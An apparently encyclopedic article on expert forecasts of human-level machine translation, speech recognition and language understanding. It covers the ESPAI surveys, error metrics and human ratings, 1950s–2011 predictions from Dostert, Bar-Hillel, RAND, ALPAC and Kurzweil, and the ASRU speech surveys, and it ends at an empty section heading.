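# Expert forecasts of human-level machine translation, speech recognition and language understanding

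## What the forecasts ask, and what counts as human level

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict when computers will handle language as well as people do. Their forecasts cover translation, speech recognition (turning speech into text) and language understanding, a loose term for tasks such as answering questions or writing an essay. Individuals and committees made the early predictions, but since the late 1990s many have come from surveys of specialists.

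The best-known forecast comes from the 2016 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs with academic collaborators. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the machine learning researchers surveyed expected AI to outperform humans at "translating languages (by 2024)".

Respondents to the translation question in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* had to estimate when a machine could translate about as well as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. This is a much lower standard than matching a professional translator.

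The paper is inconsistent about whether the translation milestone means matching an amateur or an expert. Its table of full descriptions labels the milestone "Translate (vs. amateur human)" and gives a median of eight years from 2016, based on 42 respondents. But the caption of its main timeline describes every milestone as matching or beating expert or professional performance. When the paper came out, a writer at the translation trade outlet Slator noticed the difference and told readers that 2024 was the date for amateur translation, but most people who repeat the figure leave that out.

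### The comparator

A milestone is a described task, and respondents estimate when it will be achieved. The comparator is the person or group that a machine must match to reach the milestone. In translation, the comparator is usually an untrained bilingual, a professional translator or a team of experts, and these are easily confused. For example, the 2018 paper *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* contrasts a 2016 claim about "average bilingual human translators" with a 2018 claim about professionals, though the two claims produced similar headlines.

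The 2016 survey used a team of human experts as the comparison for translating a newly discovered language with the help of a single document in that language and a known one, as with the Rosetta stone. Respondents expected machines to reach this level about eight years later than amateur-level translation. That gap doesn't estimate how long machines need to go from amateur to expert level, because the two forecasts were also for different tasks. A third translation item, on learning to translate speech from subtitled films, had no human comparison. The survey's 32 tasks did not include translating ordinary texts as well as a professional.

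For transcription, the survey's standard was "a typical human" listening to varied accents in a noisy place, who has probably never been paid to transcribe anything. An average working transcriber would be a higher standard, and a professional with a second person checking the work would be higher still.

The human standard varies most in language understanding. One 2016 milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, so the standard is a good student. Another was answering "easily Googleable" factual questions, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, better than an expert on the topic who has internet access. Expertise gives little advantage on such questions, so this standard is lower than it sounds. Benchmarks often take their human score from crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and a careful expert may do much better.

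The choice of human comparison therefore determines just part of what makes a milestone hard. The 2016 question requires only the quality of an amateur translator, but across most popular languages, which is more than any one bilingual person could cover.

### Feasibility and adoption

Respondents in the ESPAI surveys estimate when a task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it if it chose to. They were instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to, and their estimates don't cover when such a system would be widely used.

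What labs can build may differ from what people use. A lab might be able to build a transcriber that copes with every accent but see no profit in it, and the milestone would still have been reached even though nobody could buy the product. Millions of people may also use a translation app that falls short of a competent bilingual, because it is free and good enough for reading a menu. Neither user numbers nor the lack of a product can settle whether such a forecast came true, so anyone scoring the forecasts has to judge what a lab could have built.

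The task questions set no limit on cost, whereas the survey's questions about whole occupations required machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than human workers. The occupation questions also included the reminder "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept these definitions for the 2023 survey, but they suspect that some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway when answering the occupation questions.

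### A date stands for a spread of probability

"By 2024" means that the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in that year, not that 2024 was a deadline. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about half of their milestones should arrive later than such dates.

Each respondent in fact gives three points on a curve that shows how the chance of the milestone having happened rises with time. The surveys collect those points in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent says in how many years the event will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent says how likely the event is within set periods, which for the 2016 tasks were 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's method note has 25 years in the middle; the questionnaire had 20.)

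For example, an invented researcher, Ines, answers the translation question in 2016. She thinks the milestone could come soon, leans towards the mid-2020s and allows for a long delay. If the question fixes the probabilities, she answers 2, 8 and 20 years (2018, 2024 and 2036). If it fixes the years, she gives a 60% chance within 10 years, 90% within 20 and over 99% within 50. Her opinion is the same both times, so all her answers fit a single curve. Each real respondent saw only one version, and those who saw fixed years tended to give later dates.

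To pool the answers, Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%. They call this year the "median", a word that can also mean the middle answer among respondents. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists those middle answers for amateur-level translation, which were seven years for a 50% chance in one framing and a 50% chance at ten years in the other. So 2023, 2024 and 2026 could each be called the survey's median date for the same milestone.

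### Word error rate

To check a forecast, somebody has to measure the machine against the comparator. For speech recognition the standard measure is word error rate. A scoring program lines up the transcript with a reference transcript, counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

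WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "she said the train leaves at ten from platform four", which has ten words, and the machine writes "she said train leaves at ten from the platform for". It has dropped one "the", added another and turned "four" into "for". Three errors in ten words give an error rate of 30%. Dropping "the" counts as much as transcribing "ten" as "two", although only the second gives the wrong departure time.

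The human score is calculated the same way. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) explains that a human error rate is, strictly, the difference between two transcribers, one of whom serves as the reference. For conversation, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes, there is no objective ground truth beyond human transcription. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) points out that because transcribers make mistakes, a measured rate mixes the system's errors with those in the reference. For example, a machine that correctly transcribes a mumbled word is marked wrong if the reference transcriber misheard it.

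The human error rate also depends heavily on how hard the transcribers try. For years researchers cited a rate of 4% for telephone conversation, which *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) traces to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported a better-documented measurement. They added a standard test set, without comment, to the weekly batch of recordings that Microsoft sent to a commercial vendor, where one transcriber typed each recording and a second corrected it. The resulting transcripts had error rates of 5.9% on calls between new acquaintances discussing a set topic and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives.

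IBM then put more work into transcribing the same recordings. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) describes three transcribers who worked independently, each spending 12 to 14 times the length of the recording on a first pass, and a fourth, senior transcriber who checked their work. The best resulting transcript had an error rate of 6.8% on the calls between friends and relatives, mainly because it left out far fewer words than the vendor's professionals had. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.0% on those calls, about the same as the vendor's professionals but much higher than IBM's transcribers.

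### Automatic translation scores

Word error rate works tolerably because a recording has roughly one correct transcript, whereas a sentence has many correct translations. The older automatic translation scores, such as BLEU and chrF, count how many words or strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "The meeting was called off", the correct translation "They cancelled the meeting" scores badly, while "The meeting was not called off" scores well despite meaning the opposite.

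Newer metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict the rating a person would give, and some versions need no reference translation. They follow human judgement more closely, but they are opaque and sometimes misjudge good translations. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) shows a short English passage with four Czech translations, where the one that people rated lowest (70%) received the highest automatic score (86.0%).

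Scoring against a reference also assumes that the reference is correct and better than the machine's version, which was reasonable when machine translation was poor. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked this assumption with data from WMT, the annual conference whose organisers run the field's main translation contest. Annotators had marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. A machine that avoids such an error can lose points for it. Kim and colleagues also planted errors in references to test the metrics. When they swapped one name for another, even the two most robust metrics scored the same translation higher against the corrupted reference than against the original in about a quarter of segments, and chrF did so in 98%.

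References need not be purely human work either. WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 metrics task would be machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of the references in one such set, had the highest chrF score against that set but came eighth in human ratings. Developers can also tune a system towards a metric by generating many candidate translations and keeping the one that the metric scores highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that human evaluation would replace it.

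### Human ratings

The simplest method of human evaluation is direct assessment, in which a rater reads a translation and gives it a single score, usually from 0 to 100. The score depends heavily on what the rater compares the translation with. Raters who know only the target language see a reference translation instead of the original, and *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that crowd workers then favour literal machine output over human translations that depart from the reference.

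Error annotation requires more work from raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators read whole documents and mark each error using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which lower scores are better. A major error, one that changes the meaning or breaks the grammar, adds 5 points. A minor imperfection adds 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. A segment with one wrong name and one clumsy phrase would score 6.

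They applied the scheme to ten translations in each of two language pairs from the 2020 WMT contest, including those by the top machines and two or three by humans. Nearly all of these already had WMT ratings from 0 to 100, and among those that did, a human translation scored lowest in each language pair. The professionals who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers don't fully explain the difference, since the original raters for English to German were researchers and translators. But those raters had supplied less than one usable score per segment on average, compared with three for the error annotation.

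In error span annotation, a cheaper compromise, raters mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then give a score from 0 to 100. The screen layout still affects the results. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked professional translators to rate ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them by a human. The human version ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three side by side.

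### Why one test shows parity and another does not

Human parity is a test result that puts the machine's output level with the human comparator's. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), by Microsoft researchers, defined it as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the quality scores that people gave to machine translations and to human ones. This definition is workable, but a weak test makes it easier to meet. A test with few sentences or careless raters can miss a real gap in quality.

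*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines three choices that can affect whether machine translation is judged equal to human translation: who the raters are, how much of the surrounding text they see, and how the reference translations were made. Surrounding text matters because a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot tell that a translation calls a character "he" in one paragraph and "she" in the next, or that a translated contract uses two names for the same thing.

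Averages can also hide failures. The *Last Translation Benchmark* includes the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three leading systems translated it into Czech with a feminine word for "nurses", and each scored zero. The human translator got it right. The benchmark's contributors look for sentences that systems get wrong, so a poor result is weak evidence of how well machines translate a typical page of text. But such mistakes help explain why the public still regards machine translation as unreliable despite claims of "layman human parity" in widely used languages, since one bad mistake may be enough to make a reader stop trusting it.

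## Predictions by individuals and committees, 1954 to 2011

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

The first famous forecast of machine translation came out of a public demonstration on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York, where an IBM 701 computer translated Russian sentences into English within seconds. Linguists from Georgetown University supplied the sentences, and an operator who knew no Russian punched them onto cards. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), lists the sentences' subjects as politics, law, mathematics, chemistry, metallurgy, communications and military affairs.

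That range made the system look more general than it was. Its dictionary held 250 Russian words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that six rules covered all the words in about sixty sentences. The rules changed word order, chose between meanings, and dropped or added words as English required.

Léon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the approach, warned the audience that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic conversion of meaning between languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "important functional areas of several languages" (Kenny 1954, *Christian Science Monitor*). IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a machine designed for translation within three to five years, by which time the Georgetown linguists thought they could finish their part (*New York Times* report, reprinted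 in Hutchins 1994).

Dostert was optimistic because he thought about 100 rules would be enough for scientific and technical writing. Hutchins (2004) records that Dostert expected those rules to cover 20,000 words. The vocabulary would therefore grow 80-fold while the number of rules grew about 17-fold. This assumes that most new words behave like the old ones, which is hard to establish from sixty sentences written with a 250-word dictionary.

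The five years ran out in January 1959. By then American groups were spending about $1.5 million a year on machine translation, according to Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, who had toured most of them a few months earlier. One Georgetown team said that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was close. At its recent demonstration, however, the machine mostly translated text that the team had already analysed. Given a text for which the team had prepared only the vocabulary, it produced English that was far from good and sometimes ungrammatical. (Bar-Hillel had this from others, as he did not attend.)

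The supporting technology for reading printed text was also late. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler, who led the Seattle group, promised a device that would read a whole printed page "in about two years". In 1959 the best estimate Bar-Hillel knew of was that it would take another five years.

### Bar-Hillel's argument against full automation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had worked on machine translation since 1951. He came to believe that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He compared machines with the average qualified translator. He accepted that such a translator makes mistakes, some of which even a poor machine avoids, so he said he was comparing averages only.

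Bar-Hillel (1960) makes the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, using the sentence "The box was in the pen." In the example, little John has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Most languages use different words for these, so a translator must choose. Any competent reader picks the playpen without noticing the choice, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do so.

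Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues thought that more context would solve the problem. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge to the text. The story about John doesn't give the size of anything, but readers already know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen.

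Another of his examples shows why looking at which words occur together isn't enough. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the French *plume*, a writing pen, in "The pen was in the inkstand". It will also choose *plume* in "The inkstand was in the pen", where that is wrong.

Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the machine the missing knowledge "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia. He added that the number of facts a person knows is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine doing the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for how to make one do it.

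Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they turned up sometimes, a translation service that promised human quality would need a person to correct the output. He also thought that partial success misled people about how much work remained. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles all but four words and leaves three options for each, only 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the job looks nearly done. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining work to take many times the effort of everything before it.

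He therefore recommended systems in which a machine and a human editor shared the work, and he thought these could soon compete commercially with human translators. Masterman (1959), replying to an earlier version of the argument, also lowered the target. She argued that fully automatic translation was feasible if it only had to be "reasonably idiomatic".

### Where the argument failed, and what is left of it

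Bar-Hillel's argument depended on the claims that translating some ordinary sentences takes knowledge of the world and that no machine could have and use such knowledge. The first claim still looks right, but the second was wrong.

He pictured programmers writing down facts one at a time, together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Present systems are neural networks that learn to predict words from very large collections of text, and in doing so they pick up regularities about toy boxes, playpens and many other things that nobody has listed for them. His point about infinite knowledge does not rule this out because, as he conceded, a system does not have to store a consequence it can work out. His evidence was that nobody had proposed a workable method by 1960, which is a good reason to doubt a five-year forecast but cannot justify his word "altogether".

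Elsewhere in the 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel made a narrower prediction, limited to machines unable to learn. He doubted that they "will ever be able to consistently produce high-quality translations". That prediction has held up, since the systems that now translate well all learn. But he also told his colleagues that they overestimated the value of statistics, and those systems came from statistical learning from text.

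Current language models correctly interpret the sentence about the box in the pen, but this is weak evidence because they may have learned from the decades of textbooks and articles that include it. A new sentence of the same kind is a better test. One example is the sentence about two record-holding nurses, which three leading systems mistranslated into Czech. Translating it correctly requires knowing that people who hold a men's record are men.

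Sentences like Bar-Hillel's still cause errors in machine translation. Whether machines meet his target despite these errors depends on which of his two standards applies. If one such error is enough to require a human editor, machines still fall short, and so would many human translators. If the comparison is between averages, as he said it was, a rare error matters only as much as it lowers the average. Measuring that effect requires tests on ordinary texts, since no single example can show it.

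Bar-Hillel's warning about fluent errors has held up better than his proof. Some groups in the 1950s were willing to accept smooth output that was right about 95% of the time. He thought this was dangerous, because readers would get poor translation in a "misleading and soothing disguise" and have few clues that anything was wrong. He preferred a machine that showed where its output was uncertain, for example by printing several possible translations of a word for an editor to choose from. Most translation apps today show a single fluent version, as he advised against.

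### The RAND Delphi study

Dostert and Bar-Hillel each gave their own opinions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to collect expert opinion more systematically. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, divided into six panels on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space. More than half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants.

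They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting, so that forceful speakers and senior names have less influence. There were four rounds, about two months apart:

1. The panel on scientific breakthroughs suggested inventions that were needed and possible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the suggestions to 49 items.
2. Each panellist spread the probability of each item over a set of future periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that person gave it a 50% chance, and then took the middle answer. For reliable weather forecasts this was 1975, with half the panel between 1972 and 1988.
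3. The organisers announced the items on which the panel broadly agreed and invited objections. For a selection of the others they showed how opinion stood, sometimes reworded the question, and asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. Panellists saw the majority view next to the minority's reasons and gave new dates.

When the organisers repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This convergence does not show that the forecasts were accurate, and some of the change in answers came from rewording the questions. The predicted date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 as the definition became more precise.

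Two panels predicted dates for machine translation. The breakthroughs panel considered "automated language translators", and the automation panel considered an "automatic language translator" with "correct grammar". Gordon and Helmer listed items in order of their median date, the middle answer among panellists. Judging by the neighbouring items, the median was between 1971 and 1975 for the plain translator and between 1974 and 1979 for the grammatical one. Their sketch of the world in 1984 accordingly includes "automatic translating machines" as an aid to worldwide communication.

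Whether these forecasts came true is hard to tell, because neither item specifies how good the translations must be. Crude word-by-word translation was already possible in 1964, and a sentence can have perfect grammar and the wrong meaning. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) includes automated translators among the predictions that came true, which is fair if they only had to exist by now, but that doesn't show that the 1970s dates were right. Gordon and Helmer themselves regretted having asked for a single date for things that develop gradually.

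The automation panel was more careful about language understanding. One item was a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. After the first answers varied widely, the organisers defined comprehension as the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median forecast settled at 1990, and the middle half of answers fell between 1984 and 2000. That definition makes it possible to score the forecast, which was decades too early.

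### ALPAC and Pierce

In April 1964, while the RAND study was being written up, the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. John R. Pierce, a communications engineer at Bell Labs, chaired the committee. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is reputed to have declared machine translation hopeless.

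Much of the ALPAC report is about whether the government needed more translation at all. It has separate sections on a possible shortage of translators and a possible excess of translation. The committee found that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Pierce (1965) had already written that "the need is being adequately filled". He noted that English made up 76% of the literature covered by *Physics Abstracts* and Russian only 14%.

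The committee asked whether a machine could produce useful text with no human translation or editing. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Part of its evidence came from the Georgetown project. When that group tried to produce usable translations in 1962, eight years after the demonstration, people had to edit the output, and the whole process was slightly slower and more expensive than human translation.

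By "no predictable prospect", ALPAC meant that it could not see when machine translation would succeed, which was reasonable in 1966. It gave no date and did not say that machine translation was impossible. It recommended continued support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and for practical ways to make human translation faster and cheaper. Bar-Hillel's "altogether" was a much stronger claim, although people often cite the two together.

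Three years later, in his 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce wrote that "general-purpose speech recognition seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited". His reasoning resembled Bar-Hillel's. According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce thought that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce inferred that general speech recognition would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also accused the field of wasting money and learning nothing solid.

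According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT resumed it several years later.

Pierce's "far away" is too vague to score, but it took 47 years for Microsoft's system to match a commercial vendor's transcribers on recorded telephone calls. He was right that recognition needs knowledge of language as well as sound, since that system also relied on statistical models of which words tend to follow which. But he overestimated how much knowledge it needs, because those models were far from having a native speaker's intelligence.

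### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose companies sold speech recognition products, gave much more specific forecasts, both about adoption, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that in 2009 people would create most of their text by dictating to a computer. He also predicted that translating telephones, which let a caller speak English while a friend in Japan hears Japanese, would be in common use for many language pairs.

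The dictation forecast failed, because in 2009 people still typed most of what they wrote. The telephone forecast also failed, unless "common" is read very loosely. Translation apps for phones existed by then, but ordinary callers did not routinely use them to talk across languages. Speech researchers have since given their own dates for some of Kurzweil's statements.

Kurzweil judged his record differently when he graded the book's predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Of 108 predictions, he counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts public bets on the future, drew attention to how he defended some of them. For example, he defended his prediction of computer displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that some existed and that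 he had never said they would be common. That defence does not work for the translating telephone, because he did say that people would commonly use it.

His date for human-quality translation came later. In a 2011 interview with the writer Nataly Kelly, he said that machines would reach human levels of translation quality by 2029, the year by which he has also bet that a computer will pass the Turing test. He was forecasting capability, not adoption, but "human levels" does not specify which translators machines must match, so 2029 could prove too early or years too late, depending on the comparison.

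### Which predictions people remember

These cases cannot be used to calculate an accuracy rate. People repeat Dostert's forecast because it clearly failed, and Bar-Hillel's because his example is short enough to quote in one line. Nobody kept a list of the cautious or dull predictions that other researchers made in the same years.

Forecasts also change in retelling. Dostert said translation "may well be" a fact in some areas of some languages. The website History of Information turns this into a claim by some participants that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. Dostert's actual forecast was still wrong, but it was more cautious than the version people now ridicule.

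Single cases can show how a forecast goes wrong. Dostert generalised from a few sentences chosen to suit the system. Bar-Hillel took the lack of a known method as proof that no method could exist. The two cases also show that experts on machine translation have not always been too optimistic.

Measuring how often forecasters are right requires scoring a complete list of forecasts, including the forgotten ones. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes one such exercise, in which a researcher named Albright asked eight experts to grade 100 old forecasts about technology in the year 2000. The experts worked independently, using a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate only if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

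## Surveys of speech researchers, 1997 to 2021

Speech researchers have produced a more complete record of forecasts. Every six years since 1997, people attending the IEEE workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU) have estimated when the same set of statements about the future of speech technology would come true. Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield began the surveys and has reported on all five. He counts every answer, so no forecasts are left out.

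Attendees at ASRU 1997 in Santa Barbara were given 12 statements and asked to "insert the year in which you estimate the statement will become true", or an X for "never". Earlier surveys had let people speculate freely. Moore (2005) explains in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* that fixed statements let him measure the spread of answers. The list grew to 20 statements in 2003, several of them from Kurzweil's books, then to 26 in 2009 and 30 in 2015.

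Respondents give a single year without a probability, so one person may mean "2030" as the most likely year and another as a safe upper limit. The medians here are the middle answers among respondents, not pooled forecasts like the ESPAI's.

A "never" counts as later than any year, so more "never" answers can make the median much later even if everyone else keeps the same date. In 2003, 47% of respondents said that people would never create most of their text by speech recognition. The median answer was 2100, but the average among those who gave a year was 2033.

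Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, combine the answers to the original twelve statements, which appeared in every survey:

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Share of "never" answers | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
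| Respondents who gave their names | 22% | 4% | 21% | 11% | 62% |

In the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the median predicted date moved 18 years later. After the third survey, Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future seemed "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". One respondent to the 1997 survey had answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this was "valid 25 years ago, and will remain valid for the next 25 years".

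### Dates for transcription and translation

The next table covers the statements closest to human-level transcription, conversation and translation. Each cell gives the median year, followed in brackets by the number of years ahead and the share of respondents who answered "never".

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 (+23, 9%) | 2030 (+27, 19%) | 2035 (+26, 19%) | 2030 (+15, 4%) | 2030 (+9, 0%) |
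| TV captioning is automatic and pervasive | 2010 (+13, 8%) | 2012 (+9, 8%) | 2020 (+11, 13%) | 2023 (+8, 5%) | 2025 (+4, 0%) |
| Public proceedings, such as court hearings, are transcribed automatically | 2020 (+23, 6%) | 2020 (+17, 4%) | 2030 (+21, 16%) | 2030 (+15, 0%) | 2030 (+9, 0%) |
| A caller can talk to a machine for over ten minutes without realising it isn't human | 2050 (+53, 30%) | 2050 (+47, 34%) | 2050 (+41, 36%) | 2035 (+20, 5%) | 2030 (+9, 0%) |
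| Translating telephones let people speak without a shared language | – | 2030 (+27, 6%) | 2040 (+31, 11%) | 2035 (+20, 0%) | 2034 (+13, 0%) |
| Machines translate a voice as well as a human interpreter | – | – | – | 2050 (+35, 15%) | 2036 (+15, 0%) |

One entry differs from the published figures. For captioning in 1997, Moore and Marxer give a median of 2010 and a gap of 3 years, but 2010 is 13 years after 1997. Their 2016 paper, also titled *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, has the same error. The gap is probably the wrong figure. The 1997 answers on captioning averaged 2031, or about 2018 without a single answer of 3001. That fits a median of 2010 much better than the median of 2000 that a 3-year gap would imply.

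With the gap corrected, the forecast for captioning fell from 13 years away in 1997 to 9 years away in 2003, although the printed figure suggests that it rose. Moore reported a larger drop, from 30 years to 15, but he compared averages, and most of that change came from one respondent who had answered with the year 3001.

The transcriber statement shows the more usual pattern. In 1997 the median respondent expected machines to match the average human transcriber in 2020, 23 years later. The median date moved to 2030 in the 2003 survey, 27 years away, and to 2035 in the 2009 survey, 26 years away. Over 12 years, the expected date had become 15 years later. Part of the shift came from a rise in the share of "never" answers, from 9% to 19%.

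The median date had been moving later, but in the 2015 survey it moved earlier, to 2030, and it was still 2030 in the 2021 survey. The gap between the survey and the median date therefore fell from 26 years to 15 and then to 9.

However, they may only have stuck to a round number. Moore had noticed in the first two surveys that respondents favour round years, and in 2021 the median for 14 of the 30 statements was exactly 2025 or 2030. In 2021, "2030" could have meant little more than "in about ten years". The next survey, due in 2027, should help show whether researchers meant the date itself. A median still near 2030 would suggest that they did, while a move to 2035 or 2040 would suggest that they again meant "in about ten years".

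The transcriber statement also doesn't specify what kind of recording the machine must transcribe or how carefully the human works. Microsoft's vendor had made almost twice as many errors on one set of telephone calls as on another, so the choice of recording could easily determine the answer. In 2015 individual answers ranged from 2013 to 2136, and some respondents noted that companies already claimed human-level performance on particular tasks. Someone who answered 2013 may have had easier recordings in mind than someone who answered 2030, without being more optimistic about the technology.

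A ten-minute telephone conversation is a harder test, since the machine has to understand the caller and reply sensibly. The median forecast for this was 2050 in each of the first three surveys. In 1997 that was 30 years later than the forecast for matching a transcriber, but by 2021 respondents expected both in 2030. Moore and Marxer attributed the change to large language models, though most people had not used one in 2021.

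The interpreter statement has the clearest human standard of the translation items, although it doesn't specify languages or settings. Its median moved 14 years earlier between the two surveys that included it. Even so, the ASRU respondents were far more cautious than some people in industry. In a timeline on his website, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Moore records a 2015 talk in which Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, predicted voice translation "as good as a human" by 2020. The 2015 ASRU median for almost the same claim was 2050.

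Huang also expected human-level transcription sooner than the ASRU workshop's respondents did. In January 2016 he expected speech recognition to match humans within three years, while their median forecast was 2030. Later that year his company's system matched the vendor's transcribers on telephone calls. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because the ASRU statement didn't name a test and Huang could pick his own.

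### Why the dates came forward after 2009

In their 2016 paper, Moore and Marxer suggest that the new confidence came from Apple's release of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the spread of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Several respondents also pointed to Amazon's Echo speaker as a sign of progress.

Two of the statements give some support to the deep learning explanation, because they concern the researchers' own methods. In 2003 most speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of hidden states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities, and n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. That year, 41% of respondents said most systems would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-grams. By 2015 both figures had fallen to 9%, and in 2021 nobody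 answered "never" to either. Over the same period, the median forecast for when systems would drop hidden Markov models moved from 2040 to 2025, and the median for n-grams moved from 2100 to 2030.

The respondents had unusually good inside knowledge of these questions, yet many could not imagine working without their existing tools. People who assume their present methods will last will naturally give late dates for anything those methods do badly. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake in 1960. The surveys can't separate the effect of new methods from that of new products, though, because both arrived between the third and fourth rounds.

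### Why the 1997 results went unpublished

Moore compiled the first results during the 1997 workshop and presented them at a plenary session. Moore and Marxer describe them as "surprisingly negative". After much discussion of how funding agencies might react, those present agreed not to publish them. The results came out in 2005, with those of the second survey.

In 1997, the median forecast for the twelve statements was 13 years away, closer than in 2003 or 2009. Respondents expected most new PCs to have dictation software by 2000 and airline booking by voice to be normal by 2007, but later respondents moved both dates back. Both predictions were too optimistic, although the community had withheld the 1997 results because it considered them too pessimistic.

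The decision also affects how much readers can trust forecasts published in that period. Researchers who depended on grants had a reason to keep their doubts private, and in this case they did. If Moore hadn't repeated the survey, the 1997 answers would probably have been lost, leaving press releases and keynote speeches as the record of what researchers expected.

On the 1997 forms, 18 people gave their names and offered to defend their answers in open discussion, but only four did so in 2003, out of a larger group. This seems to conflict with Moore and Marxer's statement that attendees felt more secure about voicing their opinions by 2003.

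### Capability and adoption in the same list

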